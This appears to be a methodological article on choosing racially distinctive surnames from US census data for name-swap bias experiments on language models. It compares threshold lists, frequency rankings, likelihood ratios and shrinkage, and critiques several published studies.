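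A minimum number of bearers would exclude most of these names, but combining it with a high cut-off for share can leave very few surnames. Requiring 10,000 bearers and a Black share of 90% leaves only Smalls. Lowering the share to 80% leaves six surnames: Washington, Pierre, Muhammad, Ruffin, Hairston and Smalls. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai set no minimum and continue down the file until they reach 100 names, so for groups with fewer qualifying surnames, the names at the end of the list are much rarer than those at the start.

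### The case for exclusive surnames

The threshold rule has the advantage of selecting the surnames that signal race most clearly, which matters when a prompt contains only a title and a surname. According to the census, at least 90% of people with each surname on a 90% list belong to the intended group, whereas slightly more than half of people named Williams are not Black. If an experiment with Williams finds no difference, the model may have treated the groups equally, or it may not have associated the name with a Black applicant.

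Kozlowski and colleagues tested how well surnames and first names identify race at different cut-offs. They drew 300 authors from a database of scientific articles, 25 for each combination of four racial groups and three bands of probability (70–79%, 80–89% and 90–100%). Two people judged each author's race from photographs, websites and CVs. For Asian authors, the names were reliable in every band. For Black authors, many inferences in the lowest band were wrong or uncertain, and reliability was higher above 90%. For Hispanic authors, the names were accurate only above 80%. The judges could assess only apparent race, and 25 authors per combination is a small sample, but the results are a reason to set a high cut-off for Black surnames in particular.

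Kozlowski and colleagues also found that at a 90% cut-off, only a small part of the population had a qualifying surname, and the method undercounted Black authors and overcounted White ones. They therefore recommend using all of a name's racial percentages instead of assigning each person to one group. That works for estimating the composition of a large set of authors, but it is harder to apply to a name-swap test, where each résumé or prompt must use one particular name.

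Exclusive surnames also signal race more consistently from place to place. In *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies*, Crabtree and Chykina (2018) showed that the probability that a surname indicates a given race varies considerably with local demographics, and more for some names than for others. They advise researchers to choose names that signal a group consistently across locations, and provide software to help find them.

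Bayes' rule shows why a high group share helps. Imagine a town where the ratio of Black residents to all others is one-tenth of the national ratio, which makes the town about 1.4% Black. If surnames are distributed within each group as they are nationally, the odds that a person with a given surname is Black also fall to a tenth:

| Surname | Black share nationally | Black share in the town |
|---|---|---|
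| Diallo | 95.6% | 69% |
| Washington | 87.5% | 41% |
| Jackson | 53.0% | 10% |

A local employer judging by experience would still usually take Diallo for a Black surname, but would have little reason to think the same of Jackson. However, employers may not know these proportions. A surname such as Gadson, whose bearers in the census are almost all Black, may not suggest any race to someone who has never met a person with that name.

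## Choosing surnames by how common they are within the group

Wei and colleagues objected that the threshold rule does not take popularity into account "in a correct probabilistic way". The rule picks the most common surnames, but only from those that pass the cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, it excludes a surname with a million bearers and a group share of 89%, but could select one with 100 bearers and a share of 91%. They warned that the resulting list may contain distinctive surnames that few people have. They instead ranked surnames by within-group frequency, P(surname | race).

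### The ranking

They started from the same 2010 census file as Aher and colleagues. They filled the withheld cells by dividing the missing percentage equally among them, removed the column for people of two or more races, and rescaled the other five columns to add up to 100%. This changes the figures for common surnames very little. The Black share of people named Smith, for instance, rises from 23.11% to 23.63%. They then applied Bayes' rule to every surname:

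P(surname | race) = P(race | surname) × P(surname) / Σₙ P(race | n) × P(n)

The sum in the denominator runs over every surname n in the file and gives the group's proportion of everyone in it. This sum is the same for all surnames, so they rank in the same order as they would by the number of group members with each surname.

The top three surnames for each group were:

| Group | Surname | All bearers | Group share | Bearers in the group |
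|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Nguyen | 437,645 | 96.45% | 422,000 |
| | Lee | 693,023 | 42.22% | 293,000 |
| | Kim | 262,352 | 94.47% | 248,000 |
| Black | Williams | 1,625,252 | 47.68% | 775,000 |
| | Johnson | 1,932,812 | 34.63% | 669,000 |
| | Smith | 2,442,977 | 23.11% | 565,000 |
| Hispanic | Garcia | 1,166,120 | 92.03% | 1,073,000 |
| | Rodriguez | 1,094,924 | 93.77% | 1,027,000 |
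| | Hernandez | 1,043,281 | 94.89% | 990,000 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Begay | 17,553 | 93.84% | 16,500 |
| | Locklear | 19,716 | 72.90% | 14,400 |
| | Yazzie | 14,949 | 94.56% | 14,100 |
| White | Miller | 1,161,437 | 84.11% | 977,000 |
| | Baker | 419,586 | 79.83% | 335,000 |
| | Murphy | 308,417 | 83.11% | 256,000 |

Wei and colleagues considered the method highly effective for the Asian, Hispanic and Native American groups, but acknowledged that the Black and White surnames were "generally less distinctive" and that fewer than half of the people with each of the top three Black surnames are Black. In a prompt that contains only a title and a surname, "Ms. Smith" poorly indicates a Black woman, because about three times as many people named Smith are White as Black. Such a weak signal tends to shrink the measured gap between groups.

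The formula multiplies the group share by the surname's overall frequency, so it ranks surnames by how many members of the group have them. The paper presents this ranking as a combination of distinctiveness and popularity, but the product does not reward distinctiveness. If another million White Americans were named Washington, the Black share of the surname would fall from 87.5% to about 13%, while its total number of bearers would become 6.6 times as large. These changes would cancel, and Washington would keep its place in the ranking of Black surnames, because the same 155,000 Black people would still have it.

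### How each surname ended up in only one group

Ranking surnames only by how common they are within each group would not have produced these lists. In 2010, about 1.73 million White people were named Smith and 1.14 million Johnson, compared with 977,000 named Miller. Such a ranking would put Smith and Johnson ahead of Miller on the White list, but neither is on it. They would also lead the Native American list, since about 21,700 Native Americans were named Smith and 18,200 Johnson, compared with 16,500 named Begay.

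The paper lists 100 surnames for each group, and no surname appears on two lists. Wei and colleagues must have assigned each surname to a single group, but they don't explain how. They mention only that the pool of names for the next stage was "de-duplicated". Judging from the lists, each surname goes to the group in which the largest share of people have it. For example, about 1.5% of Black people were named Smith, compared with 1.0% of Native Americans and 0.9% of White people, so Smith is on the Black list.

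This rule is equivalent to choosing the group with the highest over-representation ratio. Bayes' rule gives the within-group frequency as:

P(surname | race) = P(surname) × [P(race | surname) / P(race)]

The term in square brackets is the over-representation ratio, the group share divided by the base rate. A ratio of 2 means that the group's share of the surname's bearers is twice its share of the whole population. For a given surname, P(surname) is the same for every group, so the group with the highest ratio also has the highest within-group frequency.

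The base rates come from Humes, Jones and Ramirez (2011), in *Overview of Race and Hispanic Origin*, a Census Bureau report. Leaving out Hispanic people, it counts 196.8 million White people, 37.7 million Black people and 2.2 million American Indians and Alaska Natives in a population of 308.7 million. The base rates are therefore 63.7%, 12.2% and 0.73%, and they produce these ratios:

| Surname | Black ratio | White ratio | Native American ratio | List in the paper |
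|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 3.91 | 0.72 | 1.13 | Black |
| Johnson | 2.84 | 0.93 | 1.29 | Black |
| Smith | 1.89 | 1.11 | 1.22 | Black |
| Baker | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.20 | White |
| Murphy | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.93 | White |
| Miller | 0.88 | 1.32 | 0.91 | White |

The rule puts all six on the right list. Baker is a close call, since all three groups are slightly over-represented among its bearers.

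The same population counts show how large a group share a surname needs. A surname is more typical of Black people than of White people if the ratio of its Black to its White bearers exceeds the ratio in the population, 37.7 to 196.8. This happens when Black people make up more than 37.7 / (37.7 + 196.8), or 16.1%, of the Black and White bearers together. For the other groups, the break-even shares against White people are:

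| Group | Break-even share of the surname's bearers in the group and White bearers combined |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 20.4% |
| Black | 16.1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 7.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.1% |

Among Black and White people named Smith, 24.6% are Black, well above the break-even share. The figure for Baker is 15.3%, just below that share. Kelly is just above the break-even share, since 16.22% of all people with that name are Black, and it appears on the Black list, as expected.

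The rule can explain the surprising presence of Martin, James and Nelson, which are fourth, sixth and ninth on the Native American list. To qualify, a surname needs more than one Native American bearer for every 88 White bearers and for every 17 Black bearers. If 75% of a surname's bearers were White and 15% were Black, a Native American share of 0.9% would be enough. Smith (0.89%), Johnson (0.94%) and Baker (0.87%) are close to that level, so another common English surname could easily exceed it. This is weaker evidence than the calculations for Smith and Baker, because it relies on the three surnames' positions on the list, not their own percentages.

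The surname Wolfe is a clearer test. Aher and colleagues included it on their White list, so at least 90% of people with the name are White. Wei and colleagues put it on their Native American list. If they followed the inferred rule, a Native American share of only 1.0% to 1.1% would have been enough to place it there.

Two other plausible rules do not fit the lists. Assigning each surname to the group with the largest share of its bearers would have made Smith a White surname. Going through the groups in a fixed order and removing names already used also fails, because the Black list would have to come before the White one to include Smith but after it to leave out Miller, which has about 125,000 Black bearers.

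The inferred rule makes it hard for a surname to count as White. White people were 63.7% of the population, so even a surname whose bearers are all White has an over-representation ratio of only 1.57. The maximum ratio is 8.2 for Black people and 137 for Native Americans. A slight excess of Black or Native American bearers is therefore enough to keep a surname off the White list. The country's five most common surnames (Smith, Johnson, Williams, Brown and Jones) are all on the Black list, although most people named Smith or Johnson are White.

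The assignment also removes names from the Black list. NameCensus ranks Jefferson 108th by number of Black bearers, but Wei and colleagues rank it 97th. Miller, Baker and Lee all have more Black bearers than Jefferson but are missing from their list. The method selects surnames that are common in a group and also more typical of it than of any other, which is stricter than using the formula alone.

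### Overlap with the threshold lists

Both papers print 100 surnames per group from the same census file, so their lists are easy to compare:

| Group | Surnames on both lists | Examples only on the threshold list | Examples only on the list of Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 80 | Mehta, Tam, Kwon | Lee, Singh, Khan |
| Hispanic | 77 | Gallegos, Ibarra, Suarez | Cruz, Reyes, Santos |
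| White | 43 | Petersen, Roth, Hoover | Miller, Baker, Murphy |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 8 | Yellowhair, Manygoats, Twobulls | Locklear, Martin, Hunt |
| Black | 0 | Smalls, Diallo, Mensah | Williams, Jackson, Washington |

The choice of list matters little for Hispanic and Asian surnames, but switching from one list to the other replaces every Black surname.

Part of the explanation is that surnames are more concentrated in some groups than in others. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, each group's ten most common surnames covered 14.2% of Hispanic people but only 4.4% of White people in 2020, and 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population in 2010. These common surnames are also highly exclusive to Hispanic people, so Garcia and Rodriguez lead the list whether a researcher requires that at least 90% of a surname's bearers be Hispanic or ranks surnames by their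 number of Hispanic bearers. The 23 Hispanic surnames found only on Wei and colleagues' list are common but fell short of 90%.

Concentration alone cannot explain the result for Black surnames. Joshua Comenetz, who managed the surname project, told the Bureau in 2017 that Asian and Black surnames are concentrated in a similar way to Hispanic ones. Williams, Johnson and Smith together cover about 5.3% of Black Americans, more than the top ten surnames cover among White people. But millions of White Americans also have these surnames, so none of the three is near a 90% cut-off. The two rules select the same surnames only if a group's common surnames are also exclusive to it.

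White surnames are more diverse, so the two lists overlap only partly. Wei and colleagues' list begins with 11 names that are not on the threshold list, from Miller to Reynolds. The twelfth is Olson, the first name on the threshold list. After that, names from the threshold list alternate with slightly less exclusive ones, such as Kennedy and Burns. Of the first 44 surnames on the threshold list, only Wolfe is missing from Wei and colleagues' list.

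Eight names on the Native American list also appear on the threshold list. They are the first eight names there, in the same order from Begay to Becenti, and all are Navajo. Many of the other names are English surnames, including several common among the Lumbee, such as Locklear and Hunt. The list therefore covers a wider range of Native Americans, but a reader who sees "Mr. Martin" is unlikely to think he is Native American.

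Threshold lists remained in use after the criticism. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) labels its pool of surnames for simulated conversations the "50 most popular". The Black surnames it prints include Balogun, Ndiaye, Smalls and Diallo, and all of them also appear on the threshold list of Aher and colleagues. They are popular only among surnames with a high share of Black bearers.

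### Each model filters the names

Wei and colleagues tested Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, three small language models whose internal probabilities researchers could inspect. They wanted names that each model itself associated with the intended group, so they added a second stage of selection after the ranking.

For each racial group, they combined the top 300 surnames from their own ranking with the 100 from the threshold list of Aher and colleagues. This brought back the rare, exclusive surnames they had criticised. They paired every surname with "Mr." and "Ms." and asked each model to judge whether statements such as "Mr. Johnson is African American" were true or false. They tested each combination of title and surname against all five groups.

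A language model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The researchers compared the probability of "True" with the probability of "False" and calculated the log-odds:

log P(True) − log P(False)

A positive value means the model assigns "True" a higher probability. They kept a pair only if its log-odds were highest for the surname's existing group. They then chose the 17 men's and 17 women's names with the largest differences between the highest and second-highest log-odds.

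Suppose a model gives "True" a 90% probability for the statement that Ms. Diallo is African American and 20% for the statement that she is White, with the remaining probability on "False" in each case. The log-odds are 2.2 and −1.4. If White is the second-highest group, the difference is 3.6. For Ms. Williams, the probabilities might be 60% and 50%, which give log-odds of 0.4 and 0 and a difference of only 0.4. Her surname would pass the first test, since African American is its highest group, but names with larger differences would be chosen ahead of hers.

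The filter therefore favoured exclusive surnames again. Williams, Johnson and Smith, the top three Black surnames in the ranking, are not on any model's final Black list. Martin, James and Nelson are missing from the final Native American lists as well. A count of the 34 Black names chosen for each model shows how much came from the threshold list:

| Model | Names from the threshold list | West African surnames | Examples |
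|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 33 of 34 | 27 | Gueye, Diallo, Mensah |
| Mistral-7B | 22 of 34 | 1 | Parks, Manigault, Exantus |
| Llama2-13B | 17 of 34 | 5 | Jackson, Booker, Boykins |

Bolden was the only surname for Phi-2 that did not come from the threshold list. Most of Llama2's Black names were long-established African American surnames, while Mistral's included both these and Haitian surnames. No Black surname appears on all three models' lists.

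The Asian lists differ in a similar way, and again no surname is on all three. Mistral's names are mostly Vietnamese, Phi-2's include several that are common in Bangladesh, such as Chowdhury and Hossain, and only Llama2's include Japanese surnames, such as Tanaka and Watanabe.

The answers may also reflect famous people or characters. Wei and colleagues found that Phi-2 identified "Mr. Bean" as White but not "Ms. Bean", which they took as evidence that the title can obscure race. But Mr. Bean is also a British comedy character who probably appeared in the model's training data. Parks is on both Llama2's and Mistral's Black lists, perhaps because of the civil rights activist Rosa Parks. A surname can pass the filter because of one famous bearer, even if the model doesn't associate most of its bearers with any particular group.

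The true/false method worked better for some models than others. In the example about Mr. Johnson, Phi-2 assigned 96% of its probability to "True" and "False" together, compared with 67% for Llama2 and 43% for Mistral. More than half of Mistral's probability went to continuations that did not answer the question, so the comparison between its two answers may be less reliable.

The researchers also tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama2 and Mistral, which had been trained further to follow requests and match human preferences. These versions refused to guess a person's race from a name, so the researchers gave them the names selected by the corresponding base models. The tuned models still responded differently to those names in the experiment, so a name can affect a model's other answers even when the model refuses to state the person's race.

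Later researchers have also measured automatically how strongly a name suggests a group. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) ranks its first names by a distinctiveness score based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Most of the names fit their groups, but the list of Arab men's names includes Rajesh, a common Indian name. Having people check the final list would catch errors like this.

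### The Trust Game

Wei and colleagues used the filtered names in a version of the Trust Game, a standard economics experiment. One player, the investor, decides how much money to pass to the other, the trustee. The trustee receives three times that amount and may return some of it. Investing more suggests the investor trusts the trustee to share the gains. Most studies keep the players anonymous, but here the prompt gave each player's title and surname.

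The investor started with $10 and the trustee with $2, and the money passed through a banker. Wei and colleagues chose these amounts so that the investor could leave both players with the same amount. If the investor passes $2, the trustee receives $6, and both players have $8. The prompt ended partway through a sentence about how much the investor would pass, and the model had to supply the number. The researchers averaged all whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $10, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, instead of taking a single answer.

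The researchers first checked that the models understood the game by asking how much the trustee would receive from a given investment and how much each player would then have. The main experiment used only two kinds of investor, White men and Asian women, while the trustees came from all ten combinations of gender and race. For each combination, pairing 17 investor names with 17 trustee names gave 289 possible games. The researchers excluded the 17 games in which both players had the same name, leaving 272. Each model therefore played 2,720 games for each kind of investor.

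With White male investors, Phi-2's predictions differed significantly by the trustee's race but not by gender overall. The effect of gender depended on race, and the model predicted larger investments in women than in men except among White trustees. With Asian female investors, both race and gender had significant effects, and the model predicted larger investments in women in every racial group. The difference was largest among Hispanic trustees, at 1.63 standard deviations.

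The reported F-statistics give a rough idea of how much the names mattered. With White male investors, race accounted for about 9% of the variation in Phi-2's predictions, after setting aside the effects of gender and of the interaction between gender and race. With Asian female investors, race accounted for about 4% and gender for 15%. These percentages were calculated for this report and do not show which racial groups received more.

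The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama2 and Mistral also responded to both race and gender. In the base version of Llama2, the effect of gender differed between racial groups, but this interaction was no longer significant after tuning. Tuning also changed the size of the investments far more than any name did. Both models' average investments were between $4 and $5 before tuning, then rose to more than $7 for Llama2 and fell to less than $2 for Mistral.

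The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results. They treat all 2,720 games as independent, although each trustee's name appears in 16 games with the same type of investor. If a particular surname affects a model's predictions, all 16 will shift together. Individual surnames do seem to have an effect. In a sample of Phi-2's games between White men and Black women, predictions ranged from $4.36 to $5.13, though race and gender stayed the same. A safer analysis would first average the games for each name, then compare the 17 names in one group with the 17 in another.

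### Comparing models that saw different names

Giving each model its own filtered list makes it more likely that the model associates the surnames with the intended groups. If every model received the same names, one that did not associate Gueye with Black people might appear unbiased for that reason alone.

Using different surnames for each model makes differences between models hard to interpret. If Phi-2 treated Black trustees differently from Llama2, the cause could be the model or the names. Phi-2 was mostly given West African surnames, which may also suggest recent immigration, while Llama2 was given names such as Jackson and Robinson. The filter also selected each model's clearest examples of a group, so the results may not apply to people with less distinctive surnames.

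Comparisons between the base and tuned versions of the same model do not have this problem, because both versions received the same names. To compare different models, researchers could run all three models on all three lists, which would give nine sets of results. If Phi-2 showed a larger racial gap than Llama2 on every list, the difference would more likely come from the model. If every model showed a larger gap on Phi-2's list than on the other lists, the names would be the more likely cause.

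All three models date from 2023, and today's models are far more capable, so the Trust Game results are mainly of historical interest. Researchers can still apply the selection method to newer models if they can obtain the probabilities of "True" and "False" or estimate them by asking the same question many times.

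## What makes a surname typical of a group

Williams and Smalls are both typical Black surnames, but in different senses. Williams is the most common surname among Black Americans, as measured by within-group frequency. Smalls is exclusive, as measured by group share, since about nine in ten people with the name are Black. A surname can also be diagnostic of a group, meaning that it is more frequent there than in some comparison group, so learning the name makes membership more likely. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more frequent it is.

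### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio divides a surname's frequency in one group by its frequency in a comparison group:

Likelihood ratio = P(surname | group) / P(surname | comparison group)

In 2010, about 1.56% of Black people and 0.92% of White people were named Smith, a ratio of 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the name was equally common in both groups and gave no information about which one a person belonged to.

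Bayes' rule is simplest to apply with this ratio. The country had about 5.2 White people for every Black person. Dividing 5.2 by Smith's ratio of 1.7 gives about 3.1 White people named Smith for every Black person with that name.

The likelihood ratio does not depend on how large the groups are. If the Black population doubled and each surname remained as frequent within every group as before, the Black share of people named Williams would rise from 47.68% to 64.6%, but the likelihood ratio would not change.

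The ratio does depend on the comparison group. When Black people are compared with everyone else instead of only with White people, the ratio for Smith rises from 1.7 to 2.1, because few Hispanic and Asian people are named Smith. For the same reason, Smith is also more common among White people than among everyone else, with a ratio of 1.4. A comparison group this broad also makes the ratio depend on base rates again, since the ratio would change if the Hispanic population grew faster than the White one.

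When the comparison group is everyone outside the group, the likelihood ratio can be calculated from the group share and the base rate:

Likelihood ratio = [group share / (1 − group share)] / [base rate / (1 − base rate)]

Within a single group, it therefore ranks surnames in the same order as group share. The two orders can differ when the group is compared with only one other group. Suppose 60% of the people with one surname are Black, 39% Hispanic and 1% White, while 80% of those with another are Black and 20% White. The second surname has the higher Black share, but its likelihood ratio against White people alone is 21, compared with 312 for the first. A researcher comparing Black and White applicants might choose the first surname, although some readers would assume the applicant was Hispanic.

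### Representativeness and the Black name index

Psychologists and economists have used likelihood ratios to explain why some examples seem representative of a category. *The Rational Basis of Representativeness* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) defines how well an observation represents a hypothesis as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under the hypothesis divided by its average probability under the alternatives. For example, a fair coin is equally likely to produce heads-heads-tails-heads-tails and five heads in a row. The mixed sequence seems more representative of a fair coin because five heads would be much more likely with a coin biased toward heads.

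*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2016) bases a theory of stereotypes on a similar ratio. In one of its examples, about 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with about 1% of people worldwide. Red hair is therefore highly representative of the Irish, although most Irish people do not have it. According to the theory, people overestimate how common such representative traits are in the group. Similarly, the surname Washington is about 50 times as frequent among Black people as among everyone else, but only 0.43% of Black people have it.

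Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, applied a likelihood ratio to first names. They used birth certificates for more than sixteen million children born in California between 1961 and 2000, and published the final version of the paper in 2004. For each year of birth, they calculated a Black name index:

Index = 100 × P(name | Black) / [P(name | Black) + P(name | White)]

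The index equals 100 × L / (L + 1), where L is the likelihood ratio between Black and White children. A name equally frequent in both groups scores 50, and one four times as frequent among Black children scores 80. The score is also the percentage of the name's bearers who would be Black if the population had equal numbers of Black and White children and no one else.

It was useful that the index did not depend on group size because, by their figures, the Black share of non-Hispanic births rose from 12.85% to 27.72% over the period. A name that Black and White parents chose equally often would have scored 50 throughout, even though the share of children with that name who were Black roughly doubled. The average index for Black children rose from 60.9 in 1961–1967 to 71.0 in 1989–2000, so the increase reflects parents' choices and not just the larger share of Black births.

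Rare names were harder to score. Nearly 30% of Black girls received a name that no other child born in California that year had. Fryer and Levitt gave such a name the maximum score if the child was Black and the minimum if the child was White, so a single birth could produce an extreme score. To check whether rare names were driving the overall pattern, they excluded every name that twenty or fewer children had, and the results changed only slightly.

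The index also works for surnames. Smith scores 63 and Williams 84. The index is easy to read but compresses the differences among the most distinctive names. The White share is 3.78% for Smalls, according to *Black Last Names Starting With S*, and 1.84% for Diallo, according to Surname Origin's *Diallo*. These figures give nearly identical scores of 99.2 and 99.6, although the likelihood ratios are 124 and 270.

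### Eight surnames on three measures

The table uses 2010 figures and compares each group with everyone outside it. Smith appears twice because it is common in both groups. The U.S. Census Bureau gives Yoder's White share as almost 98%, and the other figures for Yoder and Olson are approximate.

| Surname | Group | Group share | Within-group frequency | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Black | 23.11% | 1.56% | 2.1 |
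| Williams | Black | 47.68% | 2.13% | 6.5 |
| Washington | Black | 87.53% | 0.43% | 50 |
| Smalls | Black | 90.49% | 0.03% | 68 |
| Diallo | Black | 95.64% | 0.02% | 156 |
| Smith | White | 70.90% | 0.92% | 1.4 |
| Miller | White | 84.11% | 0.52% | 3.0 |
| Olson | White | 95% | 0.08% | 11 |
| Yoder | White | 98% | 0.03% | 28 |

The more common one of these White surnames is among White people, the lower its group share. The Black surnames nearly follow the same pattern, except that Williams ranks above Smith on both measures. But a common surname can still be distinctive of one group. About 2.2% of Hispanic people were named Garcia, slightly more than the proportion of Black people named Williams, and Garcia's likelihood ratio was about 59, higher than Washington's.

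Group share and the likelihood ratio can rank surnames differently when the surnames belong to different groups. Yoder has a higher group share than Washington but a lower likelihood ratio. Similarly, 84% of people named Miller are White and 48% of people named Williams are Black, yet Williams has more than twice Miller's likelihood ratio. The difference comes from the base rates in the United States. Knowing that a person is named Miller raises the probability that they are White from the base rate of 64% to 84%, while the name Williams raises the probability that a person is Black from 12% to 48%.

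Immigration can still change a rare surname's likelihood ratio substantially within a decade. According to 23andMe's *Explore the Family Name Diallo*, the number of people named Diallo rose from 2,661 in 2000 to 7,502 in 2010, and their Black share rose from 90.53% to 95.64%. With the same base rate for both years, the likelihood ratio more than doubled, from 68 to 156.

### Two imaginary surnames

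Group share and likelihood ratio can both rank a surname highly even if very few people in the group have it. Suppose that only 100 Americans have a surname and all of them are Black. Its group share is 100%, and its likelihood ratio is infinite because nobody outside the group has the name. Both measures would rank it above every surname in the table, although only one Black American in 363,000 has it. The likelihood ratio of such a rare name also depends heavily on one or two people. If one of the 100 were White, it would drop to about 700, and if two were, to about 350.

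Suppose that 10% of Black people and 10% of everyone else have a certain surname. Its within-group frequency among Black people is nearly five times that of Williams, so it would top a ranking of Black surnames by that measure. It would also top the ranking for every other group. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so readers can't infer anything about race from it. About 64% of the people with this surname would be White, and a researcher might mistake this for a moderate signal if they overlooked that 64% of the population was White.

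Neither surname would be much use in a name-swap test. Few readers would have encountered the first, and the second would not suggest any group.

### Requiring both a high share and many bearers

The simplest way to avoid both extremes is to set a minimum group share and a minimum number of bearers. *Distinctively Black Names in the American Past* applied a similar rule to first names in historical census records, selecting names that were common among African Americans and that White people were unlikely to have. It then found that the same names were similarly distinctive in more than five million death certificates from Alabama, Illinois and North Carolina. Checking a second set of records helps catch names whose group share was high in the first set only by chance.

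Kline, Rose and Walters used this kind of rule to choose surnames for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Each surname had at least 10,000 bearers nationally, and a high share of them belonged to the relevant racial group in the 2010 census table. They combined these surnames with 19 first names for each race and gender to make about 500 full names per category. They sent more than 83,000 job applications and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points.

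If they paired every first name with every surname, they must have used about 26 surnames per race. Only six surnames with at least 10,000 bearers were 80% or more Black, so the Black list would have had to include less exclusive names. The 10,000-bearer minimum also excludes Diallo, which had 7,502 bearers. Setting minimums for both the number of bearers and the percentage in the group therefore excludes rare immigrant surnames and the most common surnames shared across groups, and the researcher has to justify two cut-offs instead of one.

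Kline and colleagues also tested whether employers' response rates varied among surnames within the same race, and found no statistically detectable effect. This suggests that their result did not depend on a few unusual surnames. But with about 1,600 applications per surname, each response rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test could easily miss small differences. The applicants also had distinctive first names, which may have signalled race whatever the surname. The finding is therefore weak evidence about prompts that contain only a title and a surname.

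### Sampling surnames by frequency

A list usually gives every surname equal weight, so Smalls appears as often as Washington even though almost fourteen times as many Black people have the surname Washington. Researchers can instead set a minimum group share and then draw the surnames that meet it in proportion to how common they are within the group. The results then represent the people in the group who have a qualifying surname.

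Among the forty surnames counted earlier at a cut-off of 80% Black, Washington would account for 39% of the draws, followed by Pierre with 7% and Muhammad with 4%. If models respond to individual surnames as well as to race, the average from this uneven sample is only about as precise as one from six surnames used equally often.

At a cut-off of 50%, Jackson becomes the most frequent surname, with about 19% of the draws, and Washington falls to 8%. The sample is more varied, but many of the names are weaker signals of race. With either cut-off, the weighting makes the sample representative only of people whose surnames meet it, which at 80% leaves out about 99% of Black Americans.

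### Adjusting the likelihood ratio for rare names

Another option, which statisticians call shrinkage, is to keep every surname but make it harder for a rare one to get an extreme score. One simple version gives each surname a fixed number of imaginary bearers with the same racial mix as the whole population, then calculates the likelihood ratio. The imaginary bearers pull a rare surname's ratio strongly towards 1 and have almost no effect on a common one's.

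The next table shows the effect of adding 100 or 1,000 imaginary bearers, of whom 12.3% are Black:

| Surname | Actual bearers | Unadjusted ratio | With 100 added | With 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, all Black | 100 | Infinite | 9 | 1.8 |
| Diallo | 7,502 | 156 | 124 | 43 |
| Smalls | 12,435 | 68 | 63 | 39 |
| Washington | 177,386 | 50 | 50 | 48 |

Adding 100 bearers moves the imaginary surname from first place to last. Adding 1,000 also puts Washington ahead of Diallo and Smalls. The method has no sharp cut-off, but the researcher must choose how many bearers to add, and that choice can change which surname comes first.

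Researchers usually take the logarithm of the adjusted ratio, which gives the log-odds. On this scale, a surname that is 50 times as frequent in the group is as far from zero as one that is 50 times less frequent. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed a method of this kind to find the words that best distinguished Democratic from Republican speeches in the US Senate. They also divided each score by its standard error:

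Score = log-odds / standard error

This last step gives common surnames higher scores, because their log-odds are more precise. Without any imaginary bearers, Williams scores about 1,190, Washington 540, Smith 500, Smalls 140 and Diallo 90. Smith's likelihood ratio is only 2.1, but it ranks third because the census counts so many Smiths that the ratio is almost certainly greater than 1. A researcher who wants names that clearly signal a group should rank them by the adjusted log-odds and use the standard error only to screen out unreliable ones.

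### Name lists in two recent studies of language models

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested four language models on decisions about job applicants, loans and emergency patients. They published all thirty full names they used, five for each combination of gender and White, Black or Hispanic. Men and women of the same racial group had the same five surnames:

| Group | Surnames |
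|---|---|
| White | Walsh, Baker, Schroeder, Sullivan, O'Brien |
| Black | Washington, Jackson, Robinson, Booker, Jefferson |
| Hispanic | Rodriguez, Hernandez, Gonzalez, Ramirez, Morales |

The surnames were chosen for "strong association with the intended group", with no stated numerical cut-off. Among the five Black surnames, the share of bearers who are Black ranges from 44.93% for Robinson to 87.53% for Washington. About 2.3% of Black Americans have one of these five surnames, while 0.2% have one of the thirteen most common surnames that pass a 90% cut-off. The chosen names are therefore more familiar, but they signal race less consistently. Baker is the weakest of the five White surnames. It is only about 6% more frequent among White people than among Black people, so nearly all the information about race in "Greg Baker" comes from the first name.

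To check whether their results depended on any one name, Morla and colleagues removed each full name in turn and repeated part of the analysis. For each job applicant or other case, they took the difference between the highest and lowest scores across the six combinations of race and gender, then averaged these differences. In hiring, removing Allison Schroeder changed the average the most, by 3.29 points on a 100-point scale. In lending and medical triage, which used five-point scales, the largest change was 0.42.

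They concluded that no single name accounted for the result. However, the racial and gender differences they detected in hiring were also small. In the four tests that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, White men had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group. The spread within each case is not directly comparable to the gap between group averages, which is a different measure. To test whether one name caused the gap, the researchers would need to remove it and recalculate the group averages.

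Removing one full name leaves its surname in the experiment, because a person of the other gender has it too. In a separate check, Morla and colleagues removed both people named Schroeder, because human raters had found Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest name to pronounce. White men still had the lowest scores in three of the four tests, and the gap widened in two. This check gives better evidence that the result did not depend on that surname, but the researchers acknowledged that five names per group were too few to separate the effects of individual names from the effect of the group.

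*Bias in the Tails* used one surname for each racial group: Yang for Asian applicants, Washington for Black, Vazquez for Hispanic and Schwartz for White. Its stated rule required more than 90% of people with a surname to belong to the group, and Washington falls just short. Following the rule strictly would have required a much rarer name for Black applicants.

Giving every White applicant the surname Schwartz keeps the comparison between men and women simple, but readers' responses to that surname cannot be separated from their responses to White applicants in general. Some readers may associate Schwartz with German or Jewish families, for example. Using forty first names in each category does not solve this problem.

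Across the study's 928,568 summaries of applicants' résumés, no two groups differed by as much as one word or punctuation mark in average length, or by as much as 0.01 in average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. A strong response to one of the four surnames would probably have produced larger gaps, unless an opposite response to the first names had cancelled it out. Repeating the experiment with several surnames per group would test this directly.

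## Surnames that several groups share

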